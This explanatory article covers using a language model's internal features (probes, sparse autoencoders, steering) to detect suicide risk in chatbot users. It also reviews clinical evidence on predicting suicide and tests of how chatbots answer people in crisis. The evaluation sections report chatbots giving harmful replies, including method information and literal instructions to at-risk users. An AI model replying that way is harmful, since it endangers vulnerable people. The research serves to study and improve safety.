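# Using a language model's internal features to respond more safely to users in crisis

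## What internal features are and how they might help a user in crisis

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer users. The network computes long lists of numbers as it produces a reply, and users never see them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent, and they can now change some of them while the model runs. One proposed use of this research is to respond more safely to people who tell a chatbot that they are thinking about suicide. If some of the numbers reliably indicate that a user is in danger, a developer could use them to decide when to bring in help, or change them to get a better reply.

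*pSAE-chiatry*, a 2024 paper on Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B, presented an early version of the idea. Its author identified internal patterns related to suicide and found that strengthening one of them changed the model's output. The paper ends with the hope that later work will amplify helpful patterns and suppress harmful ones.

The proposal makes sense only if a model can carry the relevant information and still answer badly. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested this in medicine. It trained a simple classifier on the internal numbers of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, to tell hazardous cases from benign ones in clinical vignettes written by physicians. The classifier reached an AUROC of 98.2%, meaning that it would score a random hazardous case above a random benign one 98.2% of the time. The model's own written answers caught 45.1% of the hazards. The paper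 subtracts one figure from the other and reports a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two are not directly comparable, because AUROC measures ranking, while 45.1% is the share of hazards caught at one cut-off. A model can rank cases well and still miss many hazards if the cut-off is badly placed. Still, the model's answers missed more than half of the hazards, while its internal numbers separated hazardous cases from benign ones almost perfectly. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026), a study of how eight models answer suicidal disclosures, also treats recognising risk and responding to it as distinct tasks.

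OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that the first percentage amounted to 1.2 million people. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes new safeguards but doesn't update these percentages.

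The 0.15% estimate is uncertain because, as OpenAI warns, small differences in measurement can change the result a lot when events are this rare. If its detection system wrongly flagged one in a thousand users who were not in crisis, those errors alone would come to about 0.1% of users, two thirds of the reported figure. Missed cases would make the figure too low, and it also excludes anyone who only hints at a crisis.

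OpenAI already runs classifiers outside the chatbot that read the text of a conversation. In *Helping people when they need it most*, the company admitted that it had failed to block some content, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity. Classification is harder because a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something else after earlier signs of distress. The chatbot has to process the whole conversation to reply, so its internal numbers may contain context that a separate classifier misses.

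### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer uses the list to compute a result and adds that result to the list, so the list at layer 20 is the sum of what the earlier layers added. An activation is the list at one layer for one piece of text. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers.

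An activation can therefore be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman, 2026), a study of models trained to detect suicidal ideation, starts from the linear representation hypothesis, a common working assumption that the concepts a model uses correspond roughly to directions in this space. Each of these directions is a feature, and the activation lies further along it when the concept is present.

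Single units of the network often respond to unrelated things, which makes it hard to find features by looking at one unit at a time. A well-known example from an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by giving them directions that are nearly perpendicular. Two numbers allow only two perpendicular directions. Three directions fit if they are 120 degrees apart, but they interfere with each other, so a feature active at strength 1 produces a reading of −0.5 along each of the others. A space of thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of directions with very little interference. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the observation that units are polysemantic from superposition,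 which is one of several proposed explanations for it.

### Three ways to find a feature

**Difference of means.** Collect one set of texts with the property of interest, $A$, and another without it, $B$. Average the activations $h(x)$ over each set and subtract:

$$d = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x), \qquad u = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

The vector $u$ is the same direction scaled to length 1, and the score of a new text is the dot product $h(x) \cdot u$. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) turns the score into a yes or no by putting the boundary halfway between the average scores of the two sets. Goel and colleagues use harmful and harmless instructions as the two sets, which gives the refusal direction. This direction influences whether a model declines to answer.

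Suppose a toy model's activations have just two numbers. The first grows with vocabulary about suicide and the second with signs that the writer is in danger. Two posts from people in crisis have activations (3, 6) and (5, 4), and two everyday messages have (0, 2) and (2, 0). The means are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so their difference is $d$ = (3, 4), which has length 5, and $u$ = (0.6, 0.8). The crisis posts score 6.6 and 6.2, the everyday messages score 1.6 and 1.2, and the boundary is 3.9, so the detector classifies all four correctly. But it wrongly flags a student's essay on suicide prevention, which has activation (7, 1) and scores 5. It also misses a message from someone in danger who uses no words about suicide, which has activation (0, 4) and scores 3.2.

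The choice of texts caused both errors. The crisis posts differed from the everyday messages in vocabulary as well as in danger, and the subtraction kept both differences. Replacing the everyday messages with two essays about suicide by people who are safe, at (5, 0) and (3, 2), changes $d$ to (0, 4), the direction to (0, 1) and the boundary to 3. The student's essay then scores 1 and the message from the person in danger scores 4.

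The same problem occurs in real experiments. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion directions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the activations from the fiftieth token of each story onwards, then subtracted the average across all emotions. The directions still picked up things unrelated to emotion, so the researchers measured how activations vary across emotionally neutral transcripts and removed from each direction the main patterns that together accounted for half of that variation.

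**A linear probe.** Here a small classifier learns the direction from labelled examples. It is usually a logistic regression:

$$p(x) = \sigma\big(w \cdot h(x) + b\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until $p(x)$ comes close to 1 for texts with the property and close to 0 for the rest. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of how models represent errors, the authors train one probe per layer and keep the layer with the best AUROC, which they write as

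$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\big[\,p(x^{+}) > p(x^{-})\,\big]$$

where $x^{+}$ is a random text with the property and $x^{-}$ a random text without it. They keep the probe linear on purpose. A more powerful classifier might find some convoluted boundary that matches no direction in the residual stream, so its success would reveal less about how the model stores the information.

Learning the weights does not correct for badly chosen texts. A probe trained on the four messages in the first toy comparison gets the widest gap between crisis and everyday messages by weighting the two numbers equally, with a boundary at a sum of 5.5. The student's essay adds up to 8 and the oblique message from the person in danger to 4, so the probe repeats both mistakes, flagging the essay and missing the person in danger. A high AUROC also does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects, because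 the probe is separate from the layers that produce the reply.

**A sparse autoencoder.** Both methods above need someone to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations, and rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of them. In the version that Ghanadian and colleagues use, an encoder computes a strength $f_i$ for each feature $i$:

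$$f_i(h) = \text{ReLU}\big(w_i^{\text{enc}} \cdot h + b_i^{\text{enc}}\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so most features stay off. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features that are on:

$$\hat{h} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(h)\, w_i^{\text{dec}}$$

Each vector $w_i^{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the number of features $F$ is much larger than the number of entries in $h$. Training minimises the average of

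$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(h)\,\lVert w_i^{\text{dec}} \rVert$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many features at once, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Some variants drop the second term. For example, a Top-K autoencoder keeps only the $K$ strongest features, as *LangFIR* (2026) explains. Another variant, JumpReLU, changes the encoder so that it switches off features below a learned threshold.

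Suppose the dictionary in the toy model holds (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals 3 of the first entry plus 4 of the second, a total strength of 7, but it also equals 5 of the third alone. Both versions are exact, but the penalty is lower for the single feature, so training favours it. Similarly, if suicide vocabulary and danger usually occur together in the training text, the penalty favours a single feature for the combination, even if a clinician would want the two kept separate.

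Features also come without labels. Ghanadian and colleagues label each feature by averaging its strength over the posts on each topic, such as family issues or financial crisis, and assigning it the topic with the highest average. They note that a feature may still respond to several topics.

In 2026, researchers disputed whether the extra network is needed. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) restate the standard view in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*: individual neurons mix features, and a learned dictionary helps to separate them. However, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of a sparse autoencoder. In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread its classic evidence for superposition.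 The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), describes neurons as sparse and says they can be described concisely.

Researchers disagree partly about what to look at inside a model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". Across the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), covers 23 open models. It reports that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needs about twenty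 times as many neurons as the smallest.

Using single neurons would probably make only a modest practical difference to a crisis safeguard. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested single neurons as safety tools. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Anyone with a decent set of labelled conversations would probably still start with a probe.

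### Changing a feature while the model runs

Steering means altering activations during the computation of a reply. The simplest form adds a multiple of the direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha u$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

Clamping works on a feature from a sparse autoencoder and holds it at a chosen strength $c$, whatever the text:

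$$h' = h + \big(c - f_i(h)\big)\, w_i^{\text{dec}}$$

A gentler method, activation capping, corrects an activation only when it leaves a set range along a direction.

The student's essay is at (7, 1) and scores 5 on the mixed direction (0.6, 0.8). Adding 5 units along that direction gives (10, 5), which scores 10. Ablation gives (4, −3), which scores 0. If the autoencoder reads the feature at strength 5, clamping it to 2 gives (5.2, −1.4). Ablation lowers the second number, which stands for danger, from 1 to −3, below its value in any message the toy model has processed. Removing a direction that blends two concepts changes both of them.

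Researchers must also choose where to intervene and how strongly. Goel and colleagues ablate at every token, both after the embedding (the step that turns tokens into numbers) and after every layer, but add their direction at only one layer. They compare each intervention with a change of equal size in a random direction, because any large enough change can affect what a model writes.

### What a "suicide feature" might track

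Researchers could call a direction a "suicide feature" because it tracks the topic of the text, the user's state, or the kind of reply the model is about to give. These three often occur together in ordinary data, and readers usually can't tell from a feature's label which one it tracks.

Topic features are the easiest to find. Those of Ghanadian and colleagues are topic features because the labels describe what each post is about. A direction that activates on the student's essay may be an excellent topic feature.

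A feature meant to track a user's state needs labels that come from the user. For example, *Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition* (2025) trained a supervised sparse autoencoder on activations from Gemma-2-9B to predict participants' scores on the PHQ-9, a standard nine-item depression questionnaire, from their written answers to open-ended questions. The predictions correlated with the scores on all nine items. This ties the signal to something outside the text, but a depression questionnaire is not enough to judge whether someone is in danger now.

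Sofroniew and colleagues give reason to doubt that a model keeps one steady signal for the user's emotional state. In dialogues, they found one direction for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly perpendicular to it, for the other party's. A monitor that read the same "desperate" direction throughout a conversation would pick up the user's despair on the user's turns and the chatbot's tone on the chatbot's. They also trained a probe to identify a speaker's underlying emotion even when the speaker hid it or talked about something else. It picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the scenario, compared with 7% by chance. On ordinary documents, however, the passages that activated the probe most had little emotional content, and the researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of its training data. They note that the model may retrieve the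 information from earlier tokens when needed, which a probe on a single activation would miss.

A model's internal features can also indicate the emotional tone of the reply it is about to write. The same researchers compared emotion readings at the end of the user's message with readings at the last token before the chatbot's answer. Across eight prompts, the later readings correlated with the answer's emotional tone at 0.87 and the earlier ones at 0.59. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) similarly separates the model's reading of a request from its coming response, training one probe for whether a question calls for an outside tool and another for whether the model will use it.

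A user might write, "I've found someone to take my cat and paid back everyone I owe. Can you help me word a text to my sister so she knows none of this is her fault?" The message contains no words about suicide, so a topic feature may barely respond, but a good user-state feature should respond strongly. The model may be about to write a warm, well-written text to the sister, when the person needs someone to ask whether they are thinking of killing themselves.

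Strengthening the topic feature makes the model more likely to produce words about suicide, but those words could appear almost anywhere. They might make the text to the sister bleaker, or appear in a stock paragraph with a helpline number or in a refusal to help with the message. The model could do any of these things without asking the question that the person needed to hear.

A third number in the toy model makes the point exact. Let it measure how far the model leans towards asking about the user's safety, so that the message sits at (0, 4, 0): no suicide vocabulary, clear danger, no such question on the way. Adding 5 units of topic gives (5, 4, 0), and the third number has not moved. It moves only if later layers pass the change on. If $k$ stands for how much they pass on per unit, the third number shifts by

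$$\Delta = k\,\alpha$$

The way researchers find a feature does not determine $k$. It may be positive or zero, or it may be negative if talk of suicide makes the model more likely to refuse. Strengthening the danger number instead has its own $k$, which is uncertain in the same way.

A direction's correlation with a model's behavior sometimes predicts the effect of adding that direction. Sofroniew and colleagues measured how 35 emotion directions correlated with Claude's stated preferences between activities, then added the directions one at a time. The size of each effect closely followed the original correlation (r = 0.85). But a reply to someone in danger has to get much more right than a choice between two activities. An alarm avoids the problem of $k$. It can work even if the danger signal has no effect on the model's own reply, provided that the signal is accurate and something outside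 the model acts on it.

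## What clinical research says about recognising and answering suicide risk

The accuracy of such an alarm depends on what counts as danger. The obvious sign is suicidal ideation, which means thinking about or planning suicide. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies that recorded whether people expressed suicidal ideation and whether they later died by suicide. Only 41% of those who died had expressed it when assessed. Outside psychiatric settings, where most chatbot users are, the figure was 22%. These averages are rough, because the individual studies ranged from 0 to 97%. The studies that followed people over time did so for about nine years on average, so some people probably became suicidal long after the assessment.

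### Why people don't say

*How Common is Recent Denial of Suicidal Ideation* (Obegi, 2021), a review of 22 papers, found that about half of people who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts even when asked in the week or month before their death.

Some of these denials are true at the time. *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* reports on interviews with 26 patients of an American health system who had reported no thoughts of self-harm on a questionnaire and then attempted suicide within 60 days. Many said they had not been suicidal when they filled in the form. About a third had been drinking at the time of the attempt, and several of these described no planning. One patient said he never felt suicidal for days beforehand, but would have said yes to a question about feeling emotionally overwhelmed. Others had hidden their thoughts because they feared stigma,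 an overreaction or losing control over their own lives. One of them imagined that someone might "handcuff me and send off a whole bunch of sirens".

Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021) describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them on the telephone less than 24 hours later. People may therefore disclose suicidal thoughts to a chatbot that they would hide from a doctor. But the app asked its users about these thoughts, while a chatbot usually has to wait for the user to raise the subject.

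Many people do eventually tell someone about their suicidal thoughts. In *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults*, Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,074 adults who had ever had suicidal thoughts, and 75.6% had disclosed them. In research cited in *Characterizing Silence*, 22% of adolescents with suicidal thoughts had told nobody they were close to. Both figures are compatible with Obegi's, since a person can confide in a friend and later deny having suicidal thoughts to a doctor.

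Suicidal thoughts also come and go quickly, which may explain part of the drop between the app and the telephone. In *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking*, Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues had 105 adults with recent suicidal thoughts rate their desire and their intent to kill themselves on a phone app over 42 days. The app sent five surveys a day, and on some days it added bursts of surveys ten minutes apart. Elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. Of the 31 people who ever reported high intent, six did so only in those bursts. Current intent helped predict later intent for only two to three hours, while current desire helped predict later desire for about 20 hours.

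A risk label assigned to a user one day is therefore a poor guide to that person's risk the next night. A chatbot has an advantage over a clinic here, because the person may be writing to it while the risk is high.

### How well anyone can predict suicide

Over the past fifty years, researchers have developed many scales that sort patients into high and low risk. The scales predict so poorly that many clinical guidelines now strongly discourage their use. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records and found that machine learning predicted no better than the older scales.

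In studies that followed a group of people over time, the algorithms flagged as high-risk 45% of those who died by suicide (a sensitivity of 45%) and 5% of those who did not (a specificity of 95%). About 0.7% of the people in these studies died by suicide within a year, so only 6% of the high-risk flags were correct. For self-harm that led to hospital treatment, which is more common, the sensitivity was 46%, the specificity was 95%, and 17% of flags were correct. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents*, another 2025 meta-analysis, reports similar figures for self-injury without suicidal intent (51% sensitivity and 96% specificity).

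Pooled sensitivity was much higher, at 82%, in studies that compared known cases of self-harm with selected controls. One possible reason, suggested by the toy detector in the previous section, is that patients who have attempted suicide are easier to tell apart from healthy volunteers than from other patients in distress. At least one of the studies used healthy volunteers. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

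Assessing people much more often may help predict suicide attempts. Harvard reported that the psychologist Matthew Nock's laboratory had predicted 75% of suicide attempts in the week before they happened. The study followed more than 600 adults and adolescents who had recently received emergency or inpatient psychiatric treatment, and surveyed them up to six times a day. Agitation was a far stronger warning sign than depression. Harvard's announcement gives no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how many people the method would flag for each attempt it predicts. The participants were also at much higher risk than ordinary chatbot users.

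In a 2026 Psychiatric Times interview, *Suicide Risk Assessment in Patients Denying Suicidal Intent*, Mount Sinai psychiatrist Igor Galynker argues that clinicians should look for an acute mental state he calls suicide crisis syndrome, whether or not the patient admits to suicidal intent. He gives no accuracy figures. If he is right, a model feature that tracks agitation or a sense of being trapped could be more useful than one that tracks talk of suicide.

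### A classifier trained on real crisis chats

A chatbot safeguard only has to recognise that the person writing now may need help. This should be easier than predicting a death, because some of the evidence is in the conversation.

Thomas, Lucht and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, built a classifier to detect suicidality in chats from krisenchat, a German crisis line for young people. Three trained raters followed the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard clinical instrument, to label 1,348 sessions with users aged 14 to 25. The labels were no suicidality, suicidal ideation, and advanced suicidal engagement, which covers thoughts of a specific method, intent, preparation and attempts. A pretrained language model turned each message into a list of numbers, and a smaller network used the sequence of lists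 to label the session. The researchers trained the system on 1,011 sessions and tested it on the other 337.

The average AUROC was 0.89. The classifier correctly labelled 65% of sessions with ideation and 72% of those with advanced engagement, and most of its errors were between these two levels. It labelled only about 1% of suicidal sessions as non-suicidal, and it labelled nearly every non-suicidal session correctly.

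This is a good result, but the test was small and somewhat simplified. The researchers left out sessions that ended early or were too short to assess, both of which a deployed detector would have to handle. They also duplicated sessions from the rarer classes until all three were equally common. Under those conditions, about 70% of the classifier's alarms for each suicidal class were correct, but that figure would be far lower wherever suicidal messages are rare. Its probability estimates were also unreliable, and the researchers want them recalibrated before any clinical use.

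The test is also too small to show that the false-alarm rate is very low. After the duplication it held 420 cases, of which about 140 were non-suicidal. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of non-suicidal cases would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none in a set of 140.

### Why most alarms would be false

A false-alarm rate of 2% sounds harmless, but on a general-purpose chatbot the false alarms would far outnumber the true ones. If $\pi$ is the share of users who are in danger and $P$ is the share of alarms that are right, then

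$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}}$$

If 0.15% of users are in danger in a given week, the share in OpenAI's estimate, then a group of 1,000,000 users includes 1,500 true cases and 998,500 other users. A detector with 95% sensitivity catches 1,425 of the true cases, and its specificity determines how many of the other users it wrongly flags.

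| Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,425 | 49,925 | about 3% |
| 99.5% | 1,425 | about 4,990 | about 22% |
| 99.9% | 1,425 | about 1,000 | about 59% |

Among the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly at the time of the estimate, the first detector would raise about 40 million false alarms a week and the second about 4 million. The table also overstates the likely performance of the stricter detectors, because it keeps their sensitivity at 95%. In practice, developers usually reduce false alarms by raising a detector's cut-off, which makes it miss more people.

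The 0.15% estimate comes from OpenAI's automated analysis, not clinicians, so the true share could be higher or lower. OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. The share of the first detector's alarms that are right would be 1.4% if the true share were half the estimate, and about 8% if it were three times the estimate.

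Running the detector more often also raises the chance of a false alarm. If it checks every message with a specificity of 99.5% and its errors are independent, a user who is in no danger and sends 20 messages has about a 10% chance of triggering at least one false alarm.

*Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide* (Hayward, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) found suicidal ideation in 76.4% of psychiatric emergency presentations, but ideation was only very weakly associated with suicide. In that setting, even an accurate ideation detector would flag about three quarters of patients and give staff little help in deciding whom to see first.

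### What a good reply contains

Spittal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use these algorithms to decide who gets help. They recommend offering every patient treated for self-harm an assessment of their needs, treatment for the risk factors that can change, and aftercare that has worked in trials. A chatbot can't provide most of this, so it needs its own standard.

VERA-MH is a rubric for assessing how chatbots respond to suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested it with clinicians at Spring Health, the mental-health company that developed it. The rubric covers whether a chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it, guides the person to human care, holds a supportive conversation and stays within the limits of what an AI should do. It rates missing a sign of risk as having "high potential for harm", but seeing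 risk where there is none as only "suboptimal".

Clinicians don't fully agree on what a good reply is. Using VERA-MH, three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect. In OpenAI's reviews, experts reached the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time. Both sets of ratings measure professional judgement, so we can't tell from them whether users who receive the approved replies are less likely to harm themselves.

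In the earlier example, a user who has found a home for their cat and repaid every debt asks for help writing a text to their sister. VERA-MH calls for at least one clear question here, such as "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" A leading question such as "You're not thinking of hurting yourself, are you?" invites the answer no, and the rubric treats such questions as potentially harmful.

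*Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2024) found no apparent harm from repeatedly asking patients about suicidal thoughts, although a few gave negative feedback. This is evidence against the common worry that asking will put the idea in someone's head. People who have such thoughts often deny them, so a "no" shouldn't be treated as conclusive when the rest of the conversation suggests otherwise.

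Validating someone means acknowledging that their pain is real and understandable without agreeing that death is the answer. In *Are you having thoughts of suicide?*, a survey of 306 students who had experienced suicidal ideation, stigma was the most common barrier to answering honestly, while wanting emotional support and understanding made it easier. Obegi told Psychiatric News that clinicians tend to respond to a disclosure with a risk assessment, when they should first ask what is causing so much pain. This evidence comes from what people remember and say they want. It gives good reason to expect validation to keep someone talking, but it doesn't show that validation prevents attempts.

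The psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown developed the Safety Planning Intervention, in which a clinician and a patient write a short plan together. The plan lists, in order, the patient's warning signs, things the patient can do alone to get through a crisis, people and places that offer distraction, friends or relatives to ask for help, professionals and crisis services to contact, and ways to make the patient's surroundings safer.

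Spittal and colleagues list safety planning among the interventions that have reduced repeated self-harm. The psychiatrist Maria Oquendo told Psychiatric News that discussing in detail what set off the suicidal thoughts also helps to build rapport. A chatbot could fill in a safety plan template in seconds, but the user would miss that discussion, and results from plans made with a clinician may not apply.

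**Limiting access to means.** The last part of the plan puts time or distance between the person and anything they might use to harm themselves. The short episodes that Coppersmith and colleagues recorded help explain why a delay can save a life. Suicide rates have fallen in several countries after a common lethal method became harder to obtain. A chatbot can ask whether someone else could keep a dangerous item for a while, but it can't check that this happens. This step works best before a crisis because, for some people, only minutes pass between the first thought and the attempt.

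**Connection to people.** Spittal and colleagues also count brief contact interventions as an effective kind of aftercare. These are usually short calls or messages to check on someone after treatment. Most people surveyed by Rodriguez and colleagues had confided in someone, so a chatbot can often ask who already knows and whether that person could come over or stay on the phone tonight.

Crisis services come fifth in Stanley and Brown's plan, and a reply that gives only a hotline number leaves out the other parts. It doesn't establish whether the person is in danger or what has happened, or help them if they decide not to call. The number still belongs in the reply, since under VERA-MH it is potentially harmful not to give crisis resources to someone who needs them. But VERA-MH's best practice also includes coping strategies and help with whatever stops the person from seeking care. For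 example, someone who is afraid that police will come to their door may need to know what happens on a call before they will make one.

Too strong a response can also do harm. One of the 26 interviewed patients was still paying for involuntary ambulance trips to hospital, and another said that being taken there felt like jail. These interviews can't show how common such experiences are, or how many people a hospital stay has kept alive. VERA-MH also classifies failing to escalate immediate risk as potentially harmful. A safeguard therefore needs a way to connect users with urgent help, but it shouldn't do so for every uncertain alarm.

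### Acting on a doubtful alarm

Whether an alarm is accurate enough depends on what it triggers. Let $B$ be the average benefit of acting when the person is in danger and $H$ the average harm of acting when they are not. Acting on every alarm does more good than harm if

$$\frac{B}{H} > \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{true alarms}}$$

The right-hand side is about 35 for the detector with 95% specificity and 3.5 for the one with 99.5%. A single gentle question could easily help a person in danger more than 35 times as much as it bothers someone who is fine, but this is much harder to believe of an unannounced police visit.

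Thomas and colleagues set a far stricter limit on false alarms for krisenchat. They considered alarms for advanced engagement worthwhile at probabilities between 15% and 30%, or roughly two to six false alarms for each true one. The first detector is useless by that standard, but its alarms might still justify asking the user a question.

The same reasoning appears in a simulation that Spittal and colleagues discuss. At 95% specificity, a programme of active contact and follow-up could be cost-effective even if the test used to select people caught only 17% of cases. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, needed a test that caught 36%. Spittal and colleagues object that such a test misses more people than it finds, and those it misses go without help. This objection is serious for a clinic with a limited number of places, but weaker for a chatbot that answers everyone with care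 and uses the alarm only to add a question.

The stronger objection is that repeated false alarms lead people to hide suicidal thoughts. A student who gets a crisis message every time an essay mentions suicide may learn to ignore it. Someone who mentions despair and immediately gets a scripted reply may not mention it again. Patients in the interviews similarly described withholding their thoughts because an earlier disclosure had led to hospital. This evidence is all about clinicians, and a chatbot may deter disclosure less because it can't admit anyone to a ward.

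The number of disclosures lost depends on who gets the false alarms. Suppose that one false alarm lowers a person's chance of disclosing in a later crisis by five percentage points. If the 49,925 people whom the first detector wrongly flags are typical users, and 0.15% of them later reach a crisis, the false alarms would prevent about four disclosures. But a detector is more likely to wrongly flag people who are distressed. If 10% of those it wrongly flags later reach a crisis, the false alarms would prevent about 250 disclosures, compared with 1,425 true alarms. A question that fits naturally into the conversation would probably prevent fewer disclosures than a scripted warning, because many users would not notice that they had been flagged.

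## How chatbots now respond to people in crisis

A chatbot can fail to recognize that a user is in danger, or recognize it and still respond badly. Better detection solves only the first problem. Tests from 2025 and 2026 found both failures, in proportions that varied widely between products.

### How the tests work

In many of these tests, one language model plays a person in distress, the chatbot replies, and another language model grades the conversation. VERA-MH, the rubric described in the previous section, comes with an automated test of this kind. To check it, Bentley and colleagues used ten user profiles that varied in suicide risk and openness about it. Three language models each played every profile in conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. This produced the 90 conversations of up to 20 turns that the clinicians rated.

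The chatbot's most common serious failure was not asking whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. According to the grading model, it never established this in half of the conversations. Some of the simulated users were not at risk, so the share among at-risk users must be higher. In 12% of conversations, the chatbot didn't name a specific crisis service when it should have. It shared information about possible suicide methods in only two of the 90 conversations.

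The grading model's agreement with the clinicians' majority verdict, corrected for chance, was 0.81, slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another. It was less reliable on the worst replies. The four grading models the researchers tried caught between 77% and 85% of the ratings that clinicians had put in the most harmful category. The clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' communication 2.9 out of 5 on average, and the openness they perceived matched the user's profile in only 36.5% of ratings. A simulated user who is supposed to hint may say too much, so these tests could easily make chatbots look better at catching hints than they are.

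### Requests that don't mention distress

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 2,046 messages from 12 public datasets, a mix of counselling transcripts, support forums and synthetic conversations. GPT-4o mini sorted the messages into six kinds of crisis (suicidal ideation, self-harm, anxiety, violent thoughts, substance abuse and risk-taking) or marked them as no crisis. Each model answered every message three times, without any earlier conversation, and GPT-4o mini scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

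Few replies were harmful overall. Of the five models, GPT-5 nano had the lowest rate of harmful replies, at 0.26%, and Grok 4 Fast had the highest, at 2.79%. These averages are lowered by the 60% of messages that involved no crisis. Grok 4 Fast gave harmful replies to 6.4% of messages about suicidal ideation, compared with 0.35% for GPT-5 nano, and to 17.5% of messages about self-harm. These two categories made up a quarter of the messages but about 85% of Grok 4 Fast's harmful replies.

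The models generally did well when people stated their distress openly. They did worse when a message only asked for information that someone in crisis might want. The researchers report that the models were more likely to answer these messages with neutral or factual information, or even instructions, although they could label the same kind of message as a crisis.

This looks like the gap between what a model recognises and how it answers that the medical vignettes in the first section suggested, but the evidence is weaker. The researchers describe the pattern but don't report how often it occurs. They tested only three of the five models as labellers, and the prompt asked them to choose one category from a list. A model might choose correctly from a list without computing anything similar when it answers the message, and the replies alone can't show whether it does.

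No one knows what the senders had in mind either, so some of the literal answers may have been appropriate. When four experts labelled a smaller set of 206 messages, their average agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.55. One message in the "violent thoughts" category is a question about how to cause ringing in someone's ears, which could just as well come from someone curious about tinnitus.

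The five models were also mostly small or inexpensive, and GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024. Axios' *Study* (2026) reported in August that Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, had found the same weakness in a larger test of newer systems. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured 14 behaviours. Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* reports that the test covered 77 model versions.

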